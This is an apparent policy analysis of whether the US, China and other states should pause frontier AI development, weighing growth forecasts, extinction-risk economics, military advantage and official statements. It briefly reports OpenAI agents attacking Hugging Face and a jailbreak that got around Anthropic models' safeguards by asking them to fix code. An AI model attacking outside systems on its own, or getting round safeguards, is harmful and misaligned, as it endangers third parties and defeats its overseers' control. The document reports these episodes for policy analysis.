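*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 dangerous scenarios structured as different games. In one, a defence minister must accept limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead while a rival makes the same choice. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides in 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent of the stag hunts. Game theory suggests the gap should be wider, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern,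 choosing that action in 59 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 31 percent of the stag hunts. Results varied far more between models than between games. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 percent. Newer models have since replaced these, but an official who asked a language model whether to race could still get an answer that depended more on the model than on the situation.

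### Three quantities in dispute

The arguments that states should continue AI development, that racing defeats itself, and that states should slow down only if their rivals do too rest on different estimates of the same three quantities.

| Quantity | Continuing pays whatever rivals do | Racing defeats itself | Slow down only if rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage (*A* − *B*, or *W*) | Large and perhaps permanent | Doubtful, or as dangerous to the winner as to the loser | Large enough that stopping alone is too costly |
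| Perceived danger (*c*, *C* or λ) | Small or distant compared with defeat | Greater than the gain from winning | Serious, and likely to fall if researchers have more time |
| Visibility (how soon a rival's progress shows) | Too poor to catch a cheat in time | Good enough, since the largest projects are hard to hide | Not yet good enough, so governments should improve it first |

A government can move from one column to another without changing its values. In the example with *A* at 100 and *B* at 40, a danger of 10 leaves the two states in a prisoner's dilemma. If both came to believe that the loser would catch up quickly, raising *B* to 70, the edge from accelerating would shrink from 12 to 6, and the same danger would put them in a trust dilemma.

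## What states gain by leading, and by following

In the RAND model, a prisoner's dilemma became a trust dilemma once AGI was worth almost as much to the state that came second as to the state that came first. It is hard to tell how much a state would lose by coming second, because most estimates of AI's value combine the gains from using existing AI, from having better AI, and from having that better AI before rivals do.

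States keep the gains from existing AI during a pause in frontier development, since companies and armies can go on using the models they have. The pause delays the gains from better AI for as long as it lasts. It puts the gain from being first at risk only if a rival carries on. A leader that pauses alone may lose its place, but if everyone pauses, it should still be ahead when development resumes. For a state that was never going to lead, a pause only delays the gains from better AI.

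### What AI adds to growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has so far had small effects on American productivity, and they attribute its recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Investment in data centres has surged, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting effects are likely. If so, much of the gain from existing AI is yet to come, and firms could get it during a pause.

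Forecasts of the later gains differ widely even when economists use the same method. A common formula multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. Productivity rises by 0.75 percent if AI affects 5 percent of work and makes it 15 percent cheaper, but by 7 percent if AI affects 25 percent of work and makes it 28 percent cheaper. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that applied the same formula to different assumptions. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7.

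The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast was for the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 1.7 to 2 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. Economists saw a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, meaning that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that case their median forecast was 3.5 percent, though they thought growth in 2050 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 percent.

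If the extra percentage point of growth roughly measures what better AI is worth, reaching the faster path a year late would leave the economy about 1 percent smaller than otherwise, a loss of some $300 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The economists expected a "Manhattan Project for AI" costing about $120 billion a year to add only 0.2 points to growth by 2030, the same as a job retraining programme.

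Anthropic's economists allow for much larger gains. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI automates a growing share of mental work and displaced workers look for other jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that American GDP in 2030 would be 1.6 percent larger with AI than without it in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent larger in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is nearly 12 percent, so a government might not welcome all of that growth.

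People inside AI companies often predict economic growth of 10 percent a year or more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI's capabilities but think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth would require several things to happen together. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and automate research as well. Consumers would have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI had automated, someone would have to be able to afford the output, and the economy would have to avoid serious damage from cyberattacks. Moll and Imas have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

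Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why growth might speed up only gradually. In their model, every product depends on many tasks, and the slowest ones limit output. If AI writes a program in a minute but people need a month to test it, the program still takes a month. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

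Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth since then. The figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks industries automated and when, a measurement the economists call "heroic". The result suggests that permanently ending automation would be ruinous. A frontier pause would reduce growth much less, because firms could still automate new tasks with existing models.

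RAND simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045 to estimate the cost of a lasting restriction on AI. It found that annual growth would average 3.8 percentage points higher with autonomous AI agents than with AI limited to use as a tool. RAND says this would make the economy nearly four times larger by 2045, but an extra 3.8 points a year compounded over 20 years would only about double it. The simulation assumes that researchers have solved the safety problems that might justify a pause.

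These figures mostly measure the benefits of using AI, and a country that gets a model a year later gets those benefits a year later. None of them measures the gain from being first. The leader's companies also earn profits abroad, but Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few of the network effects that tie customers to a dominant firm. Customers can switch to a cheaper model, even a foreign one. Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

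A state that leads in building AI models may not lead in using them. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83 percent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 15.4 percent in China. China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024, which may matter more once AI can control them.

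### How much danger the growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth. He supposes that each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see how the answer depends on the level of risk.

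The calculation depends on the value placed on life. US estimates put a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so the society should run the AI. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent, and the society should switch the AI off immediately.

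As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to what they consume. With a 1 percent risk, the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and the society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

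With γ at 2, wellbeing also has a ceiling. On Jones's scale it is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite income. The extreme growth that some technologists predict would therefore justify little more risk than 10 percent growth. Jones shows this in a second model, where society either takes a single gamble on AI or continues with ordinary growth of 2 percent. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

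| How fast the value of income falls | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, so they do not lose value as people get richer. The last column rests on a strong assumption, though, since halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

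Jones compares adopting this AI now with never adopting it, whereas a pause only delays it. His formulas can also show when a delay is worthwhile. If γ is 2 and AI brings 10 percent growth, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.2 percentage points. The reduction needed is about 0.7 points if γ is 1, or if γ is 2 and AI also halves the death rate. Even a government that would accept a 29 percent risk to get longer lives should therefore wait a year if that would cut the risk to 28 percent. Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk is still falling.

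Jones's decision-maker acts for the whole world and has no rivals, so his results support a shared pause much more strongly than a unilateral one.

A state can also spend money on safety without slowing down. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most versions of his model, a government could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it placed no value on future generations. According to the economists' survey, a one-year delay would cost about the same. Whether safety spending or a delay is the better value depends on how much each would reduce the risk, and nobody has good estimates of that.

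### Whether a lead of months could decide a war

Governments also want AI for their armed forces, and some officials put speed above reliability. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, saying of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Some of the military benefit comes from AI that already exists. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and a pause on frontier AI development would not stop either country from building more.

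Analysts expect better AI to change cyber operations and intelligence as well as weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and will make both cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop. Sarah Kreps hopes that AGI will improve governments' predictions and reduce misunderstandings between them. She thinks the greater danger is a long period before AGI in which no state knows how close its rivals are to building it, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Her argument weighs against a long pause without inspection. If inspectors could show each side what the other was doing, a pause would reduce the uncertainty she worries about.

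Amodei's comparison of medieval swordsmen with Marines assumed a three-year gap, which is longer than most analysts' estimates of the US lead in AI models. But if AI made weapons research ten times faster, a country that got it six months early could complete five years' worth of ordinary research before its rival began to speed up. It could start with cyber operations, since software doesn't need a factory. It could use a new way of breaking into networks against thousands of targets within days, possibly including the rival's own AI project. A lead of months might then grow into a lead of years without armed conflict.

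James Fearon, by contrast, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. A disarming attack would have to succeed the first time, without a realistic test, against every weapon the rival had. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and keep other ways of delivering a bomb. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military superiority could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

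Jones and Tonetti's argument about slow tasks probably applies to armies too. Five years of research produces designs, but factories still have to build them and soldiers have to learn to use them. This is a strong objection to the idea that a short lead would transform submarine or missile fleets. It is weaker when applied to espionage and cyberattacks, where the product is information or code. An attacker also may not need to be better at everything. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that slow tasks delay AI's benefits but may hasten its harms, because someone who breaks one essential system, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

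A lead of months is therefore unlikely to win a war between nuclear powers outright, but it could help a lot with spying or in a crisis short of nuclear war. That is enough for a defence ministry to oppose a unilateral pause. It is a weaker objection to a shared pause, since the rival would not get the new capability either. Fearon worries more that AGI would let individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, and being first would not protect a state from that.

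### How long a lead lasts

An advantage is worth less if rivals soon share it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason through a problem before answering, and said little about how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson think competitors had already learned the most important fact, that the approach worked, from o1's release.

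Companies also copy one another more directly. Anthropic has documented how the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models as training material. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures from 2025 showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are old, but in May 2026 Anthropic still put the American lead at several months or more.

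Falling costs help followers too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a science question at the same level fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. A country that waits a year or two can therefore use AI that was once at the frontier for a small fraction of the original price.

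Computing power is harder to copy. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Better algorithms make up for some of this gap, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that they make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a country with a ninth of America's computing power, roughly Parrack's figure for China, could train the equivalent of today's best American model in two years. Buying more chips and copying others' work would shorten that time.

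Even if China had equally good models, the United States could run far more of them at once. This would matter a great deal if AI agents did most of a country's research, because nine times the computing power could support about nine times as many artificial researchers. It would matter little if people only asked AI questions.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories, large investments and practical knowledge that engineers cannot easily write down. Knowledge about frontier models leaks through papers, products and staff who change jobs, but the chips that run them depend on this kind of manufacturing.

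A training pause would therefore risk only the less durable of the two American advantages. The United States would lose less from a short pause than a comparison of models alone would suggest, unless self-improving AI turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

### States that cannot lead

The European countries, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states are unlikely to build the most capable AI before the United States or China does. For them, most of the economic gain comes from adopting AI, and many are investing heavily in the means to do so:

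- In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. France announced €109 billion of mostly private investment the same week.
- Britain set out a plan in January 2025 to increase its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030.
- Japan's government proposed at least ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by 2030.
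- India's government approved about $1.25 billion in 2024 for a national AI programme.
- South Korea's government and largest companies arranged in October 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips.
- The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in May 2025 to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

These governments' investments make more sense as insurance than as attempts to lead, although some of the governments do talk about leadership. The European Commission, for example, has said it wants Europe to become a global leader in AI. A country that depends on foreign AI could lose access in a trade dispute, or find that the best models are not for sale. Domestic data centres would let it keep running openly released models, but it would still depend on American companies for most of the best chips. Poorer countries may struggle to follow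 at all. The World Bank (2026) warns that economies without the necessary infrastructure and institutions risk being left behind.

These states have good reasons to join a pause if the United States and China agree to one. An AI catastrophe would harm them too, and they have no lead to lose. They could keep adopting existing AI during the pause, and might narrow the gap with the frontier. Some of them could still lose money if a pause reduced demand for new computing power, since South Korea sells memory chips for AI data centres and the Emirates rent out computing power.

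Countries may also disagree about how much risk growth is worth. Jones points out that people with low incomes gain more from extra consumption and so should accept more risk to get it. In his first model, with γ set to 2, Americans should refuse 10 percent growth if it carries an extinction risk above about 1.7 percent a year. In a country where people consume half as much, the limit is 4 percent. An Indian government might therefore reject a pause that a European one would accept, even if both believed the same forecasts. India could also reasonably object to a pause that began only after richer countries had built the systems they wanted.

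So far, the states outside the two great powers have mostly asked for oversight, not a pause. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

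Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres cannot make any state take part, but the call may still be useful to smaller states, which have more influence in a negotiation open to everyone than in a deal between the United States and China.

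Signing the Paris Call required little of France, since it could go on investing in AI as before. Pressing for a pause would require more. A few of these states could put pressure on both leaders, because the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as well as on Japanese equipment and South Korean memory. If these countries limited supplies together, they could slow the growth of computing power everywhere. But their companies would lose sales, and Washington or Beijing might retaliate. Each country also has an incentive to leave the restrictions to the others, since it would be safer whether or not it took part. Using this leverage would probably require a joint commitment, which the Paris Call does not contain.

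If only the United States and China paused, other states could in principle move ahead of them, but not quickly. If training efficiency tripled each year, a country with one twenty-seventh of the leader's computing power would need three years to train the equivalent of the leader's current best model. Progress would probably be slower than that during a pause, because the leading laboratories would no longer be producing new methods and models to copy. A pause of a year or two could therefore start with just the two countries. A longer one would have to include any state with enough chips to catch up. The United Arab Emirates, with its campus in Abu Dhabi, might reach that point sooner than most, although the United States could restrict its supply of chips.

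## How the United States weighs the gains against the dangers

Outsiders have to infer from what officials say and do how much their government expects to gain or lose. Statements are weak evidence, because they are easy to make and officials aim them at voters, investors and rivals. Actions that require spending money or losing political support are stronger evidence, though they may show which lobby won rather than what a president believes. US officials' statements and actions both indicate that the United States wants to lead in AI. They are less consistent about how much officials fear the technology and how much they mind China's progress.

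### What leadership promises

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the United States should lead in AI because whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also says AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time. In an opening statement, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), David Sacks says the country must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power.

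These promises don't separate the gains from having AI from the gains from having it first. One passage in the plan suggests that many of the economic gains require neither better models nor a lead. It says that AI is held back by slow adoption, particularly in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare, and not necessarily by a shortage of models or tools. A pause in frontier development would leave those gains available.

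The plan says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends research on understanding and controlling AI because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. It also warns that frontier models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and nuclear weapons, and it treats the risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. These are mostly dangers from malicious users and adversaries. The plan says little about the danger that matters most in the formal models, a catastrophe that also harms the winner.

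### What Washington has done to lead

Private companies pay for most of the American build-out. The government helps mainly by removing obstacles, and the plan recommends exempting many data centres from environmental reviews and opening federal land to them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, which has sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market.

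The models of an AI race leave out the gain from building data centres, which arrives much sooner than the gain from using AI. Stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). If training paused, people who had invested in the expectation of ever better models might sell too. A president thinking about next year's economy could therefore reject a pause that would do the country little harm over twenty years.

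The armed forces also want AI, with few conditions on its use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. The Pentagon's willingness to lose a leading supplier rather than accept limits is better evidence of how it values military AI than a speech would be, although the dispute was also about who decides how the military uses AI.

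The evidence from chip controls is less clear. The plan calls for stricter enforcement, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and pressure on allies to adopt the same rules. It also suggests using features in advanced chips that reveal their location, which could later help inspectors check that a pause is being followed. But in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government got 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is far more powerful than the chips Nvidia could sell to China before.

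In Catalini and colleagues' formula, where ψ measures how much a rival's capability reduces a state's own security, such a sale benefits the United States only if it adds more than ψ points to American capability for each point it adds to China's. A government that strongly objected to China's progress would rarely find such a sale worthwhile. Supporters of chip sales reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and so hold China back in the long run. The sale may therefore reflect a different forecast of its effects, but it is hard to reconcile with a demand for unchallenged dominance.

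### What Trump said in autumn 2026

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. According to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen".

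The next day, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) counts six posts. In one, he described the fear as "even wilder" than the investigations into his links with Russia. In another, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September he dismissed the warnings again and promised to speed up "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general.

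The tone then softened with the accord of 29 September, in which companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*).

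In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Trump's November remarks about "bad elements" were largely a return to his earlier position. He had already accepted guardrails in principle on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts. Throughout, he resisted anything that might help China catch up. If he had come to see more danger, he would probably have given something up to reduce it, such as some speed or some freedom for the companies, but the accord and the task force required neither.

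The elections are a simpler explanation for the change of tone. Data centres had become a major issue in the November midterms, and a president trying to reassure worried voters would have reason to sound more careful whatever he believed. Trump may have become more worried in private, but the public record is better evidence that his tone changed than that he saw more danger.

Trump also said on 13 September that winning the AI race would help deal with AI's risks. On this view, the danger depends on who builds the technology, and American AI is safe under the right president. Katzke and Futerman argue nearly the opposite, that winning exposes a country to war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If Washington believes that a lead makes it safer, warnings that AI is dangerous give it another reason to hurry.

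### What the government has stopped

The government did halt the release of a frontier model once. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday the administration ordered the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The administration lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and Mitchell's *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July.

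Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026) describes the episode as mostly an overreaction. Amazon had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Mowshowitz says the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix a piece of code, which led it to find security weaknesses that older models could find just as easily. Officials wanted Anthropic to remove this ability before the model returned. Mowshowitz thought this was impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to recognise what is wrong with it.

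Mowshowitz accurately calls the episode a pause in deployment, because the order concerned who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Still, the administration accepted an immediate commercial cost to a leading American company, so it does not treat every danger from AI as a hoax. In September, Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

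The administration reacted differently in July, when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. No foreigner had to misuse the agents, so the incident was much closer to the loss of control that worries Amodei. The main public response was the voluntary accord, which came more than two months later. This suggests that Washington acts faster on a danger that looks like foreign hacking than on one that comes from the AI itself. But one comparison cannot prove much, especially since officials already had a bad relationship with Anthropic.

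Congress has done less. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying the most powerful systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. Like the June order, the bill mainly targets the release of AI systems. ABC11 reports that lawmakers agree AI needs more guardrails, but that even narrow attempts to write rules have failed.

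U.S. states have gone further than Congress. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even California's law does not limit how fast a company may improve its models. Chip export controls slow frontier development more than any other American rules, but they slow it in China.

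### Whose gains and dangers count

Trump's reasons for backing AI are partly personal. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, lists the attractions as a race America is winning, a historic building boom, rising stocks, and technology leaders competing for the president's attention. Basu thinks Trump now sees the boom as his own achievement. If so, slowing it would be a personal loss for Trump, separate from any loss to the country.

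Some companies reinforce this view. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called AI's risks overblown, and during an interview on 14 September he put Trump on speakerphone and the two agreed. A long pause would give companies less reason to buy Nvidia's chips. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from industry groups, including a group for smaller technology firms, which welcomed the plan as a way to counter China. Amodei, by contrast, told reporters on the day of the accord that AI's risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

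The security agencies worry about theft. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that in early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. An official who sees AI chiefly as something rivals steal will want more secrecy and tighter controls. To that official, a shared pause would seem irrelevant, and the inspections it needs might even look like another way to steal.

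Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails", but not if they meant losing America's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, went further and wanted action "so that we can slow down" development, without making this conditional on China. Neither proposed concrete steps.

Americans are more worried about AI than their government is. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (reported by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

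Neither result shows that people want a pause. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a slightly slower pace, better protection for jobs, or no data centre nearby. The Quinnipiac figure also combines the somewhat concerned with the very concerned. Neither question required a choice between slowing down and letting China lead, which is how Trump and Johnson frame the issue. Support for restraint might fall if pollsters offered that choice, or rise if they added that China would slow down too.

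The United States might not adopt a pause even if a clear majority of voters supported one. Companies and investors would lose a great deal from a pause and can lobby against it full time, while each voter has many other concerns. Politicians also have an easier way to respond to local complaints about electricity bills, water and farmland, since a county can refuse a data centre without slowing AI anywhere else. If Trump vetoed a pause law, the new Democratic Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which would require many Republican votes.

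### How Washington probably ranks the four outcomes

The hardest question is whether the White House would prefer a race to a freeze by both sides. Catalini and colleagues' formula can show what the answer depends on. Suppose, as in the earlier example for China, that American capability is 10 and Chinese capability is 8, and that American capability will rise to 14 if the race continues. The United States then gains 4 points of capability from the race but loses ψ points of security for every point China gains. The last column subtracts 2 points for the expected loss from a shared catastrophe.

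| If the race continues | Race beats freeze if ψ is below | With a shared danger of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| China falls further behind (10) | 2 | 1 |
| The gap stays the same (12) | 1 | 0.5 |
| China draws level (14) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| China overtakes (16) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If American officials expect their lead over China to grow, they could mind a point of China's capability nearly twice as much as they value a point of their own and still prefer to race. A shared danger of 4 points or more would make the freeze better in every row. The American choice therefore depends heavily on how much danger officials see, and a president who publicly calls the danger a hoax presumably thinks it is very small.

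That suggests the following ranking for the Trump administration in late 2026. The whole ranking is an inference, since no official has published one.

| Rank | Outcome | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States races and China holds back | The stated goal of dominance; chip controls | High |
| 2 | Both race | Belief that winning reduces the risks; gains from the boom | Moderate |
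| 3 | Both hold back | Little weight on shared danger; a lead left unused | Moderate |
| 4 | The United States holds back and China races | Trump's and Johnson's fear of losing the lead | High |

This is a Deadlock game, in which a treaty offers a state nothing. Better inspection would not persuade such a government to negotiate, because fear that China would cheat is not why it refuses.

The order of the two middle outcomes could easily be wrong. Trump and Johnson mostly object that restraint would let China win, and a verified slowdown by both countries would answer that objection. If that is their real objection, Washington prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race and is in a prisoner's dilemma, where inspection and penalties could make a pause last. The clearest evidence for this would be a serious American offer to slow down on terms that China could check. But Trump's enthusiasm for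 the growth AI brings suggests that Washington prefers the race, because a mutual pause would put that growth at risk even if China complied.

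## How China weighs the gains against the dangers

Chinese officials speak about AI's dangers more readily than the Trump administration does, but they are no more willing to slow down. In September 2026, Beijing warned that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability but dismissed American calls for a slowdown (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). These positions are consistent if officials think they can manage the danger without stopping, or if part of the danger is American pressure, which a pause on American terms might increase.

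### Wide use or the frontier

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the "AI+" programme to put AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for AI devices and agents to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

According to CSIS, the reasoning is that models made for particular commercial needs should bring economic benefits sooner than frontier models, and that cheap, openly released models should win customers in developing countries. China could then get large productivity gains from its factories even if its best models and chips lagged behind America's. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* that the government sees AI like electricity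 or the car, as something enormously useful that regulation can keep manageable.

It is unclear how well the strategy is working. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026. Microsoft's estimate from seven months earlier implied only about 150 million working-age users. Use has probably grown quickly, but the two figures may also measure different things. CSIS doubts that China is better than the United States at spreading AI through its economy, and cites a McKinsey survey from March 2025 that found almost identical adoption by organisations in Greater China and North America.

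If China's government mainly wants AI to be widely used, a pause in frontier training should do it little harm at first. Its hostility to a slowdown suggests that it also cares about developing frontier models.

Some Chinese companies see more to gain from AI development than from restraint. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. But Alibaba sells computing power, so it gains if customers expect to need more of it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, says in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that technology companies have strong incentives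 to make AI sound more powerful and mysterious than it is. Liu was talking about Anthropic, but Alibaba has the same incentives.

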